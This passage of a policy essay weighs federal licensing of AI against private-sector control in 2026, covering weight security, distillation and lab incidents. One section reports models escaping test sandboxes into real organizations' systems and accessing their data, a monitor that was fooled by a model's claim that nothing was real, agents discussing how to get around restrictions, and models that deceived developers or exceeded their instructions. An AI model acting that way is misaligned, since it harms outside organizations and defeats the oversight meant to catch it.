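Congress can reduce this problem by letting an agency update the numbers. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to do so regularly, and Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of an advanced system. Rules also last longer if they specify a result rather than a test. For example, a rule that a model must not give a novice serious help in making a pathogen will still make sense when today's tests are obsolete. But flexibility gives officials more discretion, which companies can challenge in court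 and an administration hostile to the rules can use to do nothing.

Another objection is that regulation favors the largest firms. Complying might cost $50 million a year, which could ruin a startup but would hardly affect a lab with $20 billion in revenue. A high threshold mostly avoids this problem. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $83 million on chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second and rent for $3 an hour, so few small companies would attempt one. A run at the Sanders–Casar threshold would cost about $8 million, which many startups could afford. The objection is much stronger against that bill than against one with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

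Large firms may also use their influence to weaken the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic describes the same proposals as sensible policies it has advocated since June. Its draft would also override some state laws. Congress therefore has good reason to be suspicious of the labs' drafts, but leaving AI unregulated would give the labs even more of what they want.

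The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Regulators may have to rely on the companies to explain how their models work and which tests are informative. Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities before 2008. A regulator could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a fund that every lab pays into. SAFE would put federal staff inside the companies, where they would learn more but might adopt the company's point of view. To reduce this risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant.

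Regulators can also judge a model without knowing how to build one. In drug regulation, the company runs the trials, and the government needs enough experts to tell good evidence from bad. This works because drug makers know how to produce good evidence. If Hastings-Woodhouse is right that labs cannot yet produce it for far more capable models, an honest licensing office would have to refuse those models, and licensing would amount to the kind of pause Sanders and Casar want.

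## The case for leaving development to private firms

Writers who want private firms to stay in charge of AI oppose requiring licenses, partly because licensing could turn into a pause in development. They think companies should decide what to build and when to release it, while the government buys AI, defends networks and punishes people who break the law.

The best-known arguments for leaving AI development to private firms appeared between March and July 2026, and most of them oppose public ownership of the labs. Even a successful argument against a 50 percent federal stake may be much weaker against a required safety test.

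### What planners cannot know

Adam Thierer makes the economic argument in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He describes markets as "a discovery process". Nobody knows in advance which designs or companies will succeed, so many firms try different things, customers choose among the results, and investors move money from the failures to the successes. Officials in charge of the industry would have to choose before seeing the results. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, so an official looking for national champions would probably have missed them.

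In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a Cato Institute article, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) recall a 1998 headline about how Yahoo had won the "search wars" and a 2007 headline about whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A government that had invested in either company as the expected winner would have picked one that later lost to competitors.

Suppose 100 firms each spend $1 billion on a different idea. Ninety fail, and ten produce something worth $50 billion each, so the country gains a net $400 billion. A planner who backed only five of the ideas, and chose no better than chance, would expect a net gain of $20 billion.

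Thierer also expects regulators to end up protecting the companies they supervise. The economist Alfred Kahn described this problem in 1971, and President Carter later brought him in to address it at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would help passengers, and Congress abolished it. However, the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft, so the example is evidence against having officials choose firms and set prices, but not against having them test whether a product is safe.

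Market prices reflect what customers will pay for, but not the harm to outsiders, such as a hospital that criminals attack using a stolen model. Government officials may know little about that danger either.

### The government as a neutral referee

Huddleston and DeHaven want the government to regulate, the market to allocate capital, and private firms to develop the technology independently. Public ownership would mix these roles, because officials who regulated a company or bought from it would also have to consider its share price. If the government owned half of a lab worth $1 trillion, a safety delay that cut the lab's value by 10 percent would cost the public $50 billion.

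Some evidence suggests that governments behave this way as owners. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (2026), Huddleston and DeHaven note that after the Treasury became General Motors' controlling shareholder in the 2008–09 bailout, the company faced political lobbying over which dealerships and factories to close. Thierer adds that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Saving a steel plant may be good policy, but similar pressure on an AI lab could keep a risky product on sale because it supported jobs in a politically important state.

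This is a convincing argument against regulating a company while owning its shares, but it does not count against binding rules, because a regulator needs rules to enforce. Huddleston and DeHaven would rely first on existing law and voluntary safety frameworks. But someone could accept everything they write about conflicts of interest and still want Congress to require tests, run by an agency with no financial interest in the results.

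### Speed as a security asset

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, believes the pace of private development helps protect the country. When Yoshua Bengio and others called for a six-month pause in 2023, Cowen (2023) replied in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* that a slowdown would damage national security and that politicians might extend it indefinitely. He returned to the subject in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" (The Free Press, March 15, 2026). Its subtitle warned that America's enemies would not slow AI down, much as Representative Waltz had argued in 2023.

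TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of the column, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

- Rivalry over military technology is a lasting feature of modern history, so dangerous uses of AI will come whether or not the United States holds back.
- The United States leads because private companies built the strongest models. Private companies also built the best models in China, where the state is far more powerful.
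- Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software projects.
- Nationalizing the labs or slowing them down would therefore give the lead to competitors.

Even a short delay in releasing a model can be expensive. Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said in June that labs recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a four-week delay costs about a fifth of the income from it. A rule that delayed every American lab equally would do less damage, but foreign labs would keep releasing models. Ball added that investors are building data centers on the assumption that American labs can sell to almost the whole world.

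Cowen sees a political benefit in those foreign sales. He told Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI With a Western Soul*, that the smartest models were "very western" and that their worldwide use might be the greatest soft-power victory in history.

The tech industry likes this argument, which also serves its interests. The trade group NetChoice warns that putting federal officials in the labs' boardrooms would halt progress, and that America "cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state."

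The weak point is the assumption that a slower America would lose its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for Forethought, argues that the country's main advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's. That advantage is worth several years, while the research lead is only a few months. Labs could therefore spend less computing power on research, keep selling their existing models, and still stay ahead. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, provided Washington makes a serious effort to get China to slow down too. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, accepts that a lead has some value but argues that AI should still be subject to the cost-benefit analysis applied to every other technology.

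A lead also does little for security unless the government can use it. Cowen recognizes this in an extract from the column, Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), where he combines faster private development with "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement".

### Government AI and free speech

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, worries about what a government might do with AI labs if it owned a share of them. On June 5, responding to Senator Sanders's plan for public ownership, he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, Sacks argued that AI will increasingly decide what people see and read, so a government that controlled it could rewrite history, watch citizens and reserve benefits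 for those who behaved as officials wanted. He told conservatives to fear this more than a central bank digital currency, and said America could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

Thierer offers evidence that officials put pressure on speech when they can. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to take away broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night comedians' remarks about the president. The government had this power because it licensed the stations, even though it did not own them.

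The free-speech argument therefore applies to licensing in a way that Cato's argument about conflicts of interest does not. An agency that could block a release in "the public interest" might demand changes to a chatbot's political answers. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the agency to specific hazards, such as help with biological weapons, and giving companies a quick appeal to a court.

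Huddleston and DeHaven raise a related concern about privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, money and politics, and a government with a stake in an AI company might gain access to data it could not otherwise obtain.

Private companies can also slant what their models tell people. Thierer's answer is competition, since someone who distrusts one chatbot can use another. That works only while there are several good chatbots, so supporters of this argument have reason to worry about private monopoly as well as government control.

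### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

All of these writers see some role for government. Cowen wants it to buy AI carefully for the military. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Huddleston and DeHaven want the government to enforce existing laws against concrete harms and limit its own use of AI and personal data.

The stated aim of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025, was to let innovation led by the private sector flourish. Under the plan, agencies were to find and repeal rules that held AI back, and developers would decide whether to publish a model's weights. The R Street Institute praised the plan in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Most of the plan's security measures were ones a government can carry out without running a lab.

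| Federal job | What the plan called for |
|---|---|
| Buying systems | Faster military adoption of AI, and high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies |
| Sharing intelligence | Collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects |
| Defending networks | Better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents |
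| Controlling exports | Stricter enforcement for AI chips, and fewer loopholes for chipmaking equipment |
| Funding research | Work on understanding and controlling models, and more computing power for academics |
| Enforcing general law | A review of earlier consumer-protection cases that might burden AI innovation |

The plan did, however, depart from the hands-off view in several places. It called for the government to evaluate frontier models for security risks, which Bullock (2025) singled out for praise in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. Evaluation is a small departure, since it gives officials information but no power to stop a release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's use of information sharing, oversight and research instead of "sweeping, reactive regulation".

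The rule that agencies should buy only politically neutral language models was a larger departure. In *Noteworthy* (2025), the Center for a New American Security's annotated version of the plan, the researcher Caleb Withers comments that ideological bias "can be in the eye of the beholder". A model that forecasts weather, for example, has to draw on climate science, which is politically contested. Sacks was the president's AI adviser when the White House adopted the rule, which gave officials some of the influence over speech that he later warned about.

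The export program also involved favoring particular companies. Akin Gump explains that officials would select industry proposals for priority status, and the chosen companies could then get federal loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. Huddleston and DeHaven's criticism of favoring companies applies to subsidized loans as well as share purchases.

The plan also put pressure on the states. Congress had just dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The plan asked agencies to consider limiting AI-related funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the administration was seeking a similar effect to the moratorium.

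### Punishing harm after it happens

Under the approach these writers prefer, a company needs no permission to release a model but is legally responsible for what the model does. Regulators and courts apply laws that are mostly older than AI, such as those on fraud, negligence and computer crime. They judge what has already happened, so they do not have to predict where the technology is going, which is hard to do. Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) that few outsiders worried much about autonomous AI agents in 2024, so a law passed that year would already have been badly out of date by 2026.

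The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, tested this approach in 2026. It opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14 it sent each company a legal demand of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that it planned to make executives testify about their products. Other AI organizations were to receive demands later.

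Congress did not have to pass an AI law for any of this. The agency can investigate business practices that may be unfair or deceptive, whatever the technology. If a lab advertised its models as safe while its staff knew otherwise, that could be deception. States have similar laws, and on the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

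But the investigation also shows the limits of these powers. A demand for documents is only a way of collecting evidence, and the FTC had not shown that either company broke the law. The agency has no general power to approve models before release. Consumer law is also easier to use against a company that breaks a promise to its customers than against one that made no promises and whose model broke into a stranger's network.

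The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offense under its general powers, though it can order the company to change its conduct. Breaking such an order can be expensive. Facebook accepted one in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. These orders often last 20 years and can require a security program with outside audits. Enforcement after harm can therefore lead to long-term supervision of one company under terms its competitors do not have to meet.

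The FTC is not an ideal neutral referee either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force, which in October told the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. Only 15 months before the FTC sent its demands, the Action Plan had called for a review of the agency's earlier cases to see whether they burdened AI companies. How strictly the government enforces a general law can change with politics.

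### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Trial and error works well when the errors are small enough to recover from. In the 100-firm example, the ten successes easily paid for the 90 failures. If one of those failures caused $10 trillion of damage, the country would lose about $9.6 trillion overall. Punishing the firm afterward would not help much, because it could pay for only a fraction of the damage.

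One argument for private development is that companies can find dangers before the public faces them. In 2026, unreleased models hacked websites during testing. No catastrophe resulted, and the labs could study what had gone wrong. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, says AI leaders should look for solutions themselves rather than pass the problem to politicians. But Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that some security incidents had previously gone undisclosed. Mandatory incident reports would therefore make this trial and error work better.

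Cowen replies that national security officials were already watching the labs. In what he calls "off the books" regulation, companies told these officials about their progress, knowing that anything alarming would reach the president and Congress and probably lead to stricter rules. That threat encouraged them to make their products relatively safe. As of March 2026, Cowen thought the system had worked fairly well, with no major catastrophe. But a few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters, since a system with a 5 percent chance of failing each year would have a better than 85 percent chance of lasting three years without failing. Cowen did not expect the arrangement to last, because someone would eventually demand a formal answer about what companies may do.

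The strongest reply is that government control could also be an irreversible mistake. Cowen thinks the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and cites the Vietnam War as a reminder that the United States is not always a force for good. A country can replace a bad product much more easily than a government that uses AI to stay in power. This is a serious reason not to put every frontier model under one federal project, but a much weaker objection to an outside test for biological weapons risk, which would leave several companies in control of their own models.

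Some people who fear premature rules still want the government to prepare for emergencies. LawAI, a legal research organization, proposes "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid overregulating now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. But emergency powers help only if officials notice the emergency in time, and a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late.

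### When export controls and contracts become direction

A government that takes a hands-off approach to AI can still end up directing its development. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* observes that the plan's security measures were broad enough to affect the entire industry. Such measures may count as direction, depending on what they cover.

An export control on an AI model lets the government decide who may use a lab's product, whereas a ban on selling AI chips to China leaves an American lab free to choose its research and release dates. In June 2026 the administration directed a private lab in this way when it suddenly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to both models for all its users. Huddleston and DeHaven want Congress to clarify the limits of these powers so that agencies cannot use export controls, contracts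 or informal pressure to favor particular companies.

Like any customer, the government can tell a lab what it wants and go elsewhere if the lab refuses. But if refusing a contract puts the lab's other business at risk, officials are using the contract to direct what it builds. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's terms, the government labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". Huddleston and DeHaven criticize this because the government could simply have canceled the contract and found another vendor.

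By the spring of 2026 the hands-off policy was weakening. The administration was preparing an order to help labs and government cybersecurity programs share information, and another Lawfare article judged that the period of limited intervention appeared to be over. In a March post on Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen explained why a supporter of private development might accept some interference. He wrote that he trusted private companies with powerful AI more than any administration, but that a government with no say would "lunge and take over the whole thing." He therefore wanted permanent, limited interference that helped somewhat with safety and gave officials some control, but not too much. A required test with a short deadline might fit that description.

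## Can the companies protect dangerous AI without the state?

Cowen trusts private companies partly because of their record, which the events of 2026 make easier to judge. Those events are also relevant to Schumer's claim that the private sector cannot protect the country. A lab may be unable to keep a foreign intelligence service away from its models, or it may lose control of them. It may also want to slow down but be unable to risk it unless its rivals do too.

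### Five levels of security

The usual standard for protecting model weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, each based on which attackers a lab at that level could probably stop.

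| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
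| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker is willing to make. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5.

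At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for copies serving customers. Nobody may work near the machines unsupervised. The lab has to make its own software and hardware or get them from an extremely reliable source. It needs eight independent layers of protection, up from two at SL3, and its overall safeguards must match those for the government's most sensitive secrets. Security comes before keeping the service running, so engineers might have to leave a serious fault unrepaired because they could not plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

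In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from "the national security community". Some of the equipment needed did not yet exist. Government specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lab that learns only from published attacks will miss many of the methods it must defend against.

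The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, government help would not make the weights safe either. RAND's examples of severe breaches include some at several US intelligence agencies.

RAND's conclusion supports Schumer on theft by foreign governments, but not on theft in general, since a lab can reach SL3 with its own money and staff. RAND also calls for the government to assist labs, not direct them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies tell the government about the models they use internally in exchange for better security and access to energy.

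A secret government project with no customers would have one real advantage, which is that it could isolate all its systems from the internet. A lab that sells access to a model has to connect that model to the internet, and RAND thought companies needed more research before they could serve customers at SL5.

### Where the labs stand

Outsiders know little about the labs' security. In *Security*, a talk about data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though this would probably become less common. A lab that allows this does not meet even SL2. The top level, SL5, is still in development, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, was only the first revision of a standard for data centers that aim to reach it.

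The best public comparison of the companies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 of them on eight commitments that leading AI companies made in 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. It used a detailed rubric and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. For weight security, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

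The study measured disclosure, and a lab has good reasons not to publish details of its defenses, so a company with a low score may still have strong security. But the public has to take the company's word for that. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. For the security of model weights, government inspectors with clearances could check a company's defenses without publishing the details.

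Even perfect protection for the weights would not protect what the staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to methods for improving models and finds 44 ways they could leak. Someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation, and labs cannot isolate their researchers the way they can isolate a computer network.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

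In distillation, a company sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The result is only an imitation, and the company needs its own model and training computers to make it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy and can run it without monitoring. RAND lists distillation as a separate method of attack because guarding the weights does not stop a person who uses the model as a customer would.

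Labs can limit how many questions each account can ask, but a determined company can open many accounts. For example, 5,000 accounts each asking 400 questions a day would collect 60 million answers in a month, and each account might look like it belongs to a busy programmer.

In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and many developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

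People who know the subject disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI models catch up with American ones. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that one unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work thought it was one of several reasons.

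The labs need the state less against customers who break their terms than against spies, because they run the service and can close suspicious accounts themselves. But each lab sees only its own customers, while an intelligence agency may be able to tell that accounts at different labs belong to the same company. A lab would also struggle to enforce its terms against a company in China, whereas the government can apply diplomatic and trade pressure.

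### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the intrusion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. Within a day, staff had halted all cyber tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most damaging case, a model accessed several hundred rows of real data in a company's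 database. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, where a model doesn't act as its developers intend. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

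Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. When its researchers recreated the worst case in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. One of the company's new monitoring systems would still have missed the original incident, because it treated the model's written statement that nothing was real as true. However, all four incidents happened in tests without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, and the safeguards for its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents.

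Outsiders were the first to find one of the problems at OpenAI. In early September, a group called Nightingale Collective reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, where they shared answers and discussed how to get around restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

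In these cases, the labs lacked competence more than willingness. Schumer doubted that companies would choose to add safeguards. These labs had added them, but the safeguards did not work, and the labs took months to find out. Anthropic's January incident, for example, went unnoticed until August.

Government-run tests can also be unsafe. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model's internet access was intentional in this case.

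### The release that OpenAI canceled

OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release it, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. Astra was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

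This is good evidence of self-restraint, because the decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It came the day before the company's annual developer event, and some customers said they would switch to Anthropic. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to show investors fast growth while assuring governments that their models were safe. But a reputation for caution might appeal to some investors, so OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. The delay was also short, since the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was expected in November, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

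OpenAI made a larger sacrifice after the Hugging Face incident by pausing training and testing of its most capable models to improve safety. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praises the decision but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. Even if the leading company is cautious, its rivals may not be, especially those that are behind. Wang and colleagues' study, in which OpenAI scored 83 percent and the average was 53 percent, also suggests this, though it scored disclosure rather than caution.

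Jackson also cites evidence about OpenAI's standard for releasing models. On the day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented false identities to deceive software developers. The canceled model may have been much worse, but OpenAI chose both the tests and the passing score, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the standard was appropriate.

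A regulator could set the standard instead, but it would need good tests, and Anthropic's experience suggests nobody has those yet. Jackson also criticizes OpenAI for seemingly taking weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. A legal deadline could more easily prevent such delays, because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. It searched for incidents that no victim had noticed, published them and then corrected its own favorable account. Earlier in the year it had also limited the release of its Mythos model. But the *Financial Times* reported in September that Anthropic had withheld a newer version, Mythos 5.1, from the British institute, which it could do because the testing was voluntary. By the next day Anthropic had signed an agreement that gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts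 and staff for at least eight weeks.

### Why rivals struggle to slow down together

In the racing model, competition makes labs careless, so the obvious solution is for them to agree to slow down together. They can cooperate on defense. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter calling for collective action against AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But signing the letter did not require any company to delay a product, as an agreement to slow down would.

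An agreement between labs to slow down could violate antitrust law. A lab that postpones a model on its own is making a business decision, but if two labs agree to wait, customers can argue that the labs conspired to deny them better products. Good intentions may be no defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. People who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a lab's lawyers have reason to worry about even well-intentioned meetings with competitors.

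Dario Amodei of Anthropic therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work could go ahead without one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They argued that the executives' public statements in favor of slowing down amounted to an unlawful deal. Similar statements are usually weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak lawsuit can make executives more careful about what they discuss.

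An antitrust waiver has its own risks, because companies allowed to meet about safety could also discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, from November, opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows.

On this point the labs do depend on the state, partly because of the state's own rules. Officials could publish guidance or grant a waiver, or Congress could impose a common limit. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a legal limit doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law.

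On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified where the threshold would be or what would count as passing.

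OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The measure is attractive because it is a single number and labs already track it during training.

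Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. A perplexity limit would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

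The exchange was friendlier than the racing model predicts. Two leading rivals agreed that some limit might be useful and shared figures that companies normally keep secret. But they did not agree on what to measure, and neither could impose its answer on the other, let alone on Google or Meta. They would also need someone to check compliance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company has begun letting staff from METR and three other organizations assess its models and monitoring from the inside, but they are there at OpenAI's invitation.

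### Telling the government first

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The labs described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they had always existed (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption, and the labs saw no immediate threat to the public.

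The labs had told the US government about the findings before they told the public, and had consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Private responsibility worked for much of this. The labs looked for dangerous abilities before release, and neither published a discovery that would have brought it enormous prestige. In July, Anthropic had published detailed attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, one of them a weakened version of a common standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that it did so because the attacks did not affect any systems in use. The company seems to have based how much it disclosed on the danger.

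However, the labs could fix only their own systems. Banks, hospitals, software makers and government departments would have to replace their own vulnerable cryptography, and a warning from a competitor or supplier would carry less authority than one from the NSA. The government also knows which secret systems depend on the affected algorithms, and it may know whether a foreign intelligence service has found the same flaws. The labs therefore needed the state to use their discovery to protect everyone else. Private firms tend to undersupply this kind of public good.

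The government also depended on the labs, since it learned of the weaknesses from them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that such knowledge is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. That arrangement may not last. If two labs found the weaknesses separately, a third could too, and it might be in another country or less willing to inform the US government.

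The government handled its part less smoothly. On December 2, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that conflicting warnings had unsettled markets and that the labs and the administration then worked together to calm them.

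The episode therefore supports Schumer's claim that companies cannot protect the country alone, but it offers little support for federal direction of research. Officials did not choose the project that led to the discovery or run the models. They contributed afterward, and only because two companies decided to contact them.

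## Does the government have the means to run AI development?

Even if companies need the state's help to protect dangerous AI, the state may not be able to develop AI itself. Supporters of a national project often cite the Manhattan Project, and skeptics the federal health insurance website that failed on its first day. Some other federal projects resemble AI development more closely than either.

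| Case | Who owned it | Who did the work | Was the government the main customer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Government | Companies and universities under Army command | Yes, the only one | An atomic bomb in three years |
| Atomic energy under the 1946 act | Government | Contractors | Yes | A growing arsenal, but no commercial power plants |
| Nuclear power under the 1954 act | Mostly private utilities | Private companies | No | Nearly a fifth of US electricity |
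| National laboratories | Government | Mostly contractors | Yes | Weapons designs, basic science and leading supercomputers |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | Drug companies | Drug companies | Yes, at first | Two vaccines in seven months |
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | Government | Contractors | Yes | Failure at launch, repair within about two months |

Private companies or universities did most of the work in all six cases, so the cases are little evidence that federal employees could build a frontier model and better evidence of what the government can get others to build.

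### The Manhattan Project

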